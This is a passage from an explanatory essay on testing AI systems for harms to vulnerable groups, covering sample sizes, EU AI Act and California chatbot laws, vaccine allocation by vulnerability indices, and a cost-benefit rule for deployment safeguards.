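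The alternative is to recruit real people or use real records, but small groups may not supply enough of either. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a chatbot fails one group 10 per cent of the time and another 5 per cent, testers need about 430 conversations with each group. The minimum of 200 in the earlier example would often miss this gap. Subtler gaps require far more data. In simulations for *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict patients' risks, 8,000 people per group gave a 73 per cent chance of detecting a five-point gap. The median group in its data had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

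A gap that fails a significance test may still be real. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) found that a content moderation system wrongly flagged harmless videos more often when it couldn't identify their language. The gap was eight percentage points, but the system couldn't identify the language of only 12 harmless videos, so a single video could account for all of it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate on those 12 ran from 5 to 45 per cent, and the comparison had about an 11 per cent chance of detecting an eight-point gap. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such cases unresolved and turning to other evidence, such as which features a system uses and how it reaches its decisions. For a benefits system, that could mean reading the rule that flags claimants instead of waiting until enough have been wrongly flagged to detect a gap.

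A computer can generate 8,000 simulated users overnight, but if they are all based on the same stereotype, the test will precisely measure how a chatbot treats that stereotype rather than how it treats real people. Simulated users are better used to search for failures, which testers can then check with a smaller number of real people or with clinicians.

### What an average hides

A chatbot that handles 99 per cent of conversations with distressed users perfectly and encourages suicide in the rest could average 9.9 out of 10. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) found a milder version of this problem in 13 open-weight models, where even the top-scoring models gave some answers bad enough to score below zero. Testers should therefore report the number of severe failures for each group alongside the group's average score.

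Evaluators also need to be careful when a test finds no failures. If 200 conversations produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (3 divided by the number of tests, at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, 10,000 distressed users with one conversation each would receive 150 dangerous answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how large a benchmark must be before a clean result is good evidence of safety. Its audit of eight sets of tests found them large enough for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

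### Severity alone

Some people would leave vulnerability out and test for the most severe harms first. A chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon could kill thousands of people, rich and poor, and no plausible vulnerability weight would make bad pension advice as important. Ranking by severity also avoids estimating who is vulnerable, which disaster indices have not done very well. At least one AI company seems to work roughly this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked down the company's safety framework for implicitly putting severe harms first without giving priority to the most probable ones.

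The argument is convincing for catastrophes, but the severity of most other harms depends on who suffers them. After the same error stopped their housing benefit, one of the two claimants lost his flat, while the other only slept badly. A tester who ranks "wrong benefit decision" by severity has to imagine someone receiving it, and will rank it too low if that person has savings. Kempermann and colleagues combine severity and vulnerability by recommending that testers prioritize highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations.

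Severity also doesn't indicate how much a test will reveal. By Kaur's argument, another 1,000 routine prompts would add almost no evidence that a one-in-ten-million catastrophe won't happen, but the same 1,000 could give a fairly good estimate of how often a chatbot fails people in distress. Catastrophic risks need their own budget and methods, such as having experts try to obtain dangerous help. A single success is enough to show a problem. If the company took the money from tests with vulnerable users, it would lose information it could have had and learn very little about the catastrophe.

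## Using vulnerability in deployment decisions

Suppose a review of the city's 12,000 stopped housing benefit payments suggests that a fifth of them were wrong. The city could respond in several ways:

- Switch the software off, or refuse to buy it in the first place.
- Stop using it for some claimants, such as those who pay all their rent from the benefit.
- Add a safeguard for everyone, such as continuing to pay during an appeal.
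- Have a caseworker review each fraud alert before the payment stops.
- Delay extending the software to other benefits until it makes fewer mistakes.
- Keep the software but direct compensation or support to the people it hurts most.

Not all of these safeguards require the city to know who is vulnerable. It can keep paying everyone during an appeal without any index, although some of the money will go to people who turn out not to be entitled to it. But caseworkers are scarce, and reviewing all 12,000 alerts would take six people about a year. If the city has the staff to review only a quarter of them, it has to choose which 3,000, and a vulnerability score is one way to do that.

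### What EU law requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a "specific social or economic situation". *How to evaluate the risks of Artificial Intelligence*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, described an earlier draft that listed only age and disability. The ban is narrow. It applies only if the system also aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people who live in poor postcodes and are in serious financial difficulty. The ban wouldn't cover the city's fraud software, which makes wrong decisions about claimants but doesn't manipulate them.

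Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the Act's list of high-risk systems. The criteria resemble the components of a vulnerability index and include whether people depend on the result, whether they can opt out, whether their age, knowledge or economic circumstances make them vulnerable, and how easily the result can be corrected or reversed. But the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas already on the list, such as education and essential services. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, don't obviously fit any of these areas, so classifying them as high-risk would probably require new legislation.

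Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to consider whether those systems are likely to harm people under 18 and, "as appropriate, other vulnerable groups". It doesn't specify how to measure vulnerability or how much harm is too much.

The impact assessments required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act apply to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some banks and insurers. They must describe the risks a high-risk system poses to the groups it is likely to affect, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong. Novelli and colleagues objected that the 2023 draft did not make clear what methods assessors would use. The final Act leaves this to a questionnaire from the Commission's AI Office.

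Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| Provision | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Article 5, exploiting vulnerabilities | Applies since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5, sexual images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
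| Article 7, adding high-risk uses | Its section of the Act applies from 2 December 2027, though the Commission has held the power since August 2024 |
| Article 9, minors and vulnerable groups | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions; from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
| Article 27, impact assessments | From 2 December 2027 |

Systems already in use have even longer to comply. If the city were in the EU, its fraud software would have until 2 August 2030. A private insurer's existing system would be exempt unless someone significantly changed its design.

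The new bans in Article 5, for example, block deployment to protect a vulnerable group. The regulation notes that fake sexual images harm women in particular, and schoolgirls have been frequent victims. The ban covers products designed to make such images, as well as general image generators that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Because the ban applies to products, it protects girls without anyone having to identify them.

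### Protection by age in California

Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. The law has extra requirements that apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor. The operator must then tell the user that they are talking to AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content.

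Adam's Law, which the governor signed in September 2026, removes this advantage of not knowing users' ages. Operators will have to either determine every user's age or apply the protections for children to everyone (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The law's default settings limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Only a parent can change these settings. Operators also have to assess the risks to children before release, undergo independent audits, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child or flattering them excessively.

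An operator could avoid collecting ages by protecting everyone, but adults who wanted to chat for more than two hours a day would then have to show they were adults. The law also gives operators a reason to exclude children. Operators that exclude them only have to check ages and publish how they do it, which may well be cheaper than making the chatbot safe for a 15-year-old.

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and deletes the three duties in SB 243, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July. As written, it seems to leave California with weaker rules for minors during those six months than it has now.

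*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that most of the 12 laws it compared protect minors only if the provider knows or has reason to know a user's age. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, instead forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. California's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, calling in the veto message for an approach that does not "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" (quoted in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* analysis).

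### What Character.AI did

Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, went from adding safeguards for minors to barring them from open-ended chat in about a year. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. The company introduced a separate model for users under 18 that December and activity reports for parents the following March. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, and it planned to lower that limit.

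Teenagers could still use other parts of the service, and the company launched stories for them in which they choose what happens next. It estimated users' ages with its own software and an outside verification service. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle the Florida case and several others on undisclosed terms.

This shows that a company can withdraw its main feature from an age group within a month, but not whether the teenagers were better off. Some may have gone back to their friends, while others may have moved to a chatbot with fewer safeguards or lied about their age. Comparing 17-year-old users, who lost the feature, with 18-year-old users, who kept it, could have measured the effect on sleep, loneliness and use of other chatbots. No such study seems to have appeared. Legislators are therefore extending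 limits on minors' use while the evidence that some teenagers came to harm is much better than the evidence that excluding them helps.

### Vaccine doses by vulnerability score

The best precedent for using an index to direct help is the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. *Disadvantage Indices Deployed to Promote Equitable Allocation of COVID-19 Vaccines* (Srivastava, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) reports that 37 states were using an index of disadvantage by the end of March 2021. States could use the scores to send more doses to disadvantaged areas, decide where to put vaccination sites, or plan outreach. The Appeal counted 29 such states and reported that at least 23 of them used the CDC SVI.

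The National Academies recommended reserving 10 per cent of doses for the most vulnerable quarter of the population. A state with a million doses would set aside 100,000 for that quarter and divide the other 900,000 equally among all four. The most vulnerable quarter would get 325,000 doses and each of the others 225,000. A neighbourhood that the index wrongly left out would receive 10 per cent fewer doses than under an equal split, which would mean a short wait for some residents.

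Vulnerable areas still fell behind in COVID-19 vaccination. *County-Level COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage and Social Vulnerability* (Hughes, Wang and colleagues, 2021) found that coverage up to 1 March 2021 was lower in more vulnerable counties, largely because of socioeconomic differences. HealthDay (2021) reported a gap of 2.5 percentage points on one of the index's measures. *Patterns in COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage, by Social Vulnerability and Urbanicity* (Barry, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) found that by the start of May, about 49 per cent of adults in the most vulnerable counties had received a dose, compared with 59 per cent in the least vulnerable.

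These figures don't show that the indices failed, since the gap might have been wider without them. California provides a better test because its policy was large and had a clear starting date. In March 2021 the state began reserving 40 per cent of doses for the least advantaged quarter of its postal areas, as ranked by its own Healthy Places Index rather than the CDC SVI. If those areas held a quarter of the population, their residents got twice as many doses per head as other Californians. *California's COVID-19 Vaccine Equity Policy* (Hoover et al., 2024) found that vaccination rates there rose by 28.4 per cent after the policy began, and estimated that the policy prevented about 160,000 cases and 679 deaths in those areas. The estimate of deaths prevented depends on a model of what would have happened without the policy, but it is still the most direct evidence that allocating doses by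 an index can help the people it is meant to help.

Directing help to vulnerable places doesn't ensure that it reaches the people who need it. *Spatial Patterns of COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage by Social Vulnerability Index* found that in Texas, access to a designated vaccination site did not close the gaps in vaccination coverage for minority populations. A site is of little use to someone who can't leave work or doesn't trust the vaccine. In February 2021, the Los Angeles Times reported that outsiders were using access codes meant for residents of Black and Latino neighbourhoods to book vaccination appointments reserved for those residents.

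### The case for protecting the most vulnerable first

The simplest argument for giving priority to vulnerable people is that it reduces total harm. A caseworker with time to check only one of the two claimants' files prevents more harm by checking the file of the man who lost his flat. This argument doesn't require special concern for poor people, as long as harm is measured in evictions as well as dollars.

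The philosopher Derek Parfit described a further reason, the priority view, which holds that helping people matters more the worse off they are. On this view, if a caseworker could spare both claimants the same amount of suffering, she should still start with the one who has less. People who reject the priority view can still accept the argument about total harm, which leads to the same decision in most real cases.

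Responsibility also matters, since the city chose the software and neither claimant did. The city saves money with it and imposes the risk of error on people who can't take their claims elsewhere. In a similar English case, *Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965), workmen had guarded a trench in a pavement with a long-handled hammer, which was enough to warn people who could see it, though a light fence would have protected everyone. A blind man tripped over the hammer and lost his hearing. The House of Lords held the board liable because about one Londoner in 500 was blind, so it should have expected a blind person to pass.

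The case supports designing for vulnerable people who will predictably encounter a system, even if they are few. A chatbot with millions of users will certainly have some who are suicidal. But the argument is about what vulnerable people are owed, and it doesn't show that a score can identify them. The board needed to know that blind people used the pavement, but it didn't need to know which pedestrians were blind.

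### Objections and replies

Restrictions can take away something useful. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, argues against age verification and blanket bans, and favours parental controls and targeted safeguards that don't cut children off from "beneficial tools". Technology companies help fund her employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, but her point is a good one. For example, a shy 16-year-old who uses a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a teacher would lose that practice under a ban.

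The best reply is to restrict features instead of people. A chatbot can help with homework without sending notifications at midnight or claiming to be in love. California's default limits mostly follow this approach. The approach works less well when the feature that attracts users is also the dangerous one, as it may be for a lonely user who returns because the chatbot is always warm and never disagrees. Companies can let adults set their own limits, which leaves the decision with the person who bears the consequences.

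Group labels can also do damage. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that calculating risk reproduces social assumptions about whose interests matter most and leaves marginalised groups out. A vulnerability index might instead put those groups at the top of the list, but portray them only as passive. Refusing to name groups also causes problems, though, because a company that never lists people with weak English among its users is unlikely to test whether its chatbot serves them well. Labels do much less harm in a test plan than in a customer's file, so developers can use them in testing and then fix the system for everybody.

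Identifying vulnerable individuals requires sensitive data that can also be used against them. The Dutch government's SyRI system combined records such as those on debts, benefits and housing to flag possible fraud, and the authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods. Officials could have used the same records to identify people who needed help. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life.

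The EU's recent amendments show how a law can limit this danger. They let developers and users of AI systems process data on matters such as health and ethnicity to detect and correct bias. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they may do so only if other data would not work, may not pass the data on, and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. An agency therefore couldn't use this permission to keep a permanent list of vulnerable claimants. A New York law on minors and chatbots, which takes effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must offer a way to verify age without government identification and must delete the age data afterwards.

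An agency can often avoid collecting data on who is vulnerable by letting people ask for protection. For example, the letter that stops a payment could include the line "Tell us if you will miss your rent." Some people won't reply, including some of the most vulnerable, so this works best alongside a safeguard that applies to everyone.

A published map of vulnerability would do little to help fraudsters choose victims, because they already have better sources. In 2021 the marketing company Epsilon agreed to pay $150 million to settle a criminal charge after employees had sold data on more than 30 million Americans to clients who ran scams, many of them aimed at older people. The CDC SVI has been public for years, and a score for a whole tract adds little to such data. A score for a named person would add a lot, so agencies can publish their method and average scores for large groups, and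 let independent auditors check the individual scores in private. This has a real drawback, since outsiders would have to rely on those auditors.

Finally, organisations may work to improve their score instead of protecting people. A benefits office judged by how many appeals it loses could make appealing harder. A county could lobby for whichever indicators bring it more money, and CalEnviroScreen's effect on funding shows that the sums can be large. The remedy is to choose indicators that are hard to improve without reducing the danger. For example, a hospital could lower its vulnerability score by proving that it can run on paper for 12 hours, which would also make it safer. Random checks of the benefits office's decisions would find errors that nobody had appealed.

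### Everyone is vulnerable, or vulnerable in layers

Two philosophical alternatives reject the idea of vulnerable groups. The legal theorist Martha Fineman, in *The Vulnerable Subject* (2008), calls vulnerability a "universal, inevitable, enduring aspect of the human condition". Everyone has a body that can fall ill and depends on institutions that can fail. Fineman thinks talk of "vulnerable populations" stigmatises the people it names and lets everyone else imagine they are self-sufficient.

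In her account, people differ in resilience, which comes from assets such as money, education, health and relationships. Families, schools, employers and the state distribute these assets, so the state is responsible for how well they do it. The city would therefore ask why its benefits office lets anyone lose their home over a single wrong alert, rather than which claimants are too fragile for the software. The obvious remedy would be to keep paying all claimants while they appeal.

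Fineman's approach is persuasive when a safeguard for everyone is affordable. It is less helpful to a manager with enough caseworkers to review only a quarter of the files. If all 12,000 claimants are vulnerable, vulnerability alone can't determine whose files are reviewed first. Differences in resilience could, but measuring them brings back something close to an index of adaptive capacity.

In *Elucidating the Concept of Vulnerability: Layers Not Labels* (2009), the bioethicist Florencia Luna criticises research ethics guidelines that list groups such as the poor or the elderly as vulnerable. She describes vulnerability as layers that depend on a person's circumstances and can be removed one at a time. For example, being a woman doesn't in itself make someone vulnerable, but a woman living in a country that doesn't respect reproductive rights has a layer of vulnerability. If she is also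 poor or can't read, she has more layers, while an educated woman with money may be able to get around some of the restrictions.

The man who lost his flat had several layers of vulnerability. He had no savings, he relied on the benefit for his rent, he worked while the advice centre was open, and he faced a short deadline. The city can remove the last two without knowing anything about him, by opening the centre one evening a week and extending the deadline. In a 2019 paper, Luna adds that the most urgent layers are those that set off others. The missed deadline led to arrears and the arrears to eviction, so the city should extend the deadline first.

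Of the two accounts, Luna's is closer to what an AI index can usefully do. It favours direct measures of conditions that a benefits office can change over demographic proxies such as age, and it suggests reporting them separately, as the CDC SVI does when it flags individual variables. Combining the layers into one score and setting a cutoff would again label some people as vulnerable. But an agency that has to ration help needs to set priorities, and Luna gives no formula for comparing one person's layers with another's.

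### How much evidence each use needs

The evidence a decision needs depends on what happens if the estimate is wrong. A simple rule is to act on a score if:

p × e × H > C

Here p is the share of flagged people who would otherwise suffer the harm, and e is the share of that harm the measure prevents. H is the size of the harm to each person, and C is the cost of the measure per flagged person, including any benefit they lose.

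Suppose the harm to each person affected, H, is $1,000. A phone call from an adviser costs $10 and prevents a fifth of the harm, so it is worthwhile if the probability of harm, p, is above 10 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 5 per cent. Excluding people from a service prevents all of the harm, but each of them loses something worth $200, so exclusion is worthwhile only if p is above 200 / 1,000, or 20 per cent. If an index flags 1,000 people of whom 100 would suffer the harm, p is 10 per cent, so calling them is worthwhile but excluding them is not. With a harm of $5,000, the thresholds fall to 1 and 4 per cent, and both are worthwhile.

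The rule allows exclusion too easily, because it lets a gain for 100 people outweigh losses imposed on the other 900, who did nothing to deserve them. Excluding people by group therefore needs more than a result just above the threshold. Such exclusion may also be illegal, depending on the group and the service.

| Use | Cost of a mistake | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Directing support | Some help goes to people who don't need it, and others miss out | Reasonable proxies that do better than a simple alternative, such as savings alone; help for anyone else who asks |
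| Safeguards for everyone | Expense and inconvenience for all users | Evidence that the harm happens and the safeguard reduces it; no index |
| Human review | Reviewers spend time on the wrong files | Proof that the score finds more damaging errors than random selection does |
| Delaying a rollout | Everyone waits, including people the system would help | A test showing that the system fails a particular group, and a date for the next test |
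| Refusing deployment | Everyone loses the system's benefits | Severe or irreversible harm that the available safeguards don't prevent |
| Excluding some users | People lose a service because of their group | Evidence that the group suffers more harm from the system, that exclusion reduces it, and that milder measures don't; a way to appeal |

Compensation should depend on what people actually lost, so it doesn't belong in the table. An index can at most help an agency find victims who haven't filed claims.

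The hypothetical benefits study described earlier shows how little a weak vulnerability index can help in choosing files for human review. Among claimants who received wrong decisions, 8 per cent of those with high scores and 6 per cent of those with low scores fell into arrears or were evicted. If a fifth of 3,000 files were wrong, reviewing the highest-scoring quarter of claimants would spare about 48 of 600 people from these harms, compared with 36 in the lowest-scoring quarter. Even if that difference is real, helping twelve more households would justify using the scores only if they cost almost nothing to produce. It wouldn't justify collecting sensitive data on all 12,000 claimants.

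No index described so far predicts harm well enough to justify denying anyone access to an AI system. Limits for children are justified on other grounds, because the law already treats minors as unable to make some decisions for themselves, their parents can decide for them, and the restriction ends when they grow up. None of these reasons applies to an adult who loses access to a chatbot because a score classes them as lonely or poor.

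Waiting for strong evidence before doing anything would also be a mistake, because people who can't appeal or complain leave the fewest records. Agencies can start with measures that cost little and are easy to stop if they don't help, such as continuing a payment for ten more weeks or having an adviser call, and collect evidence as they go.
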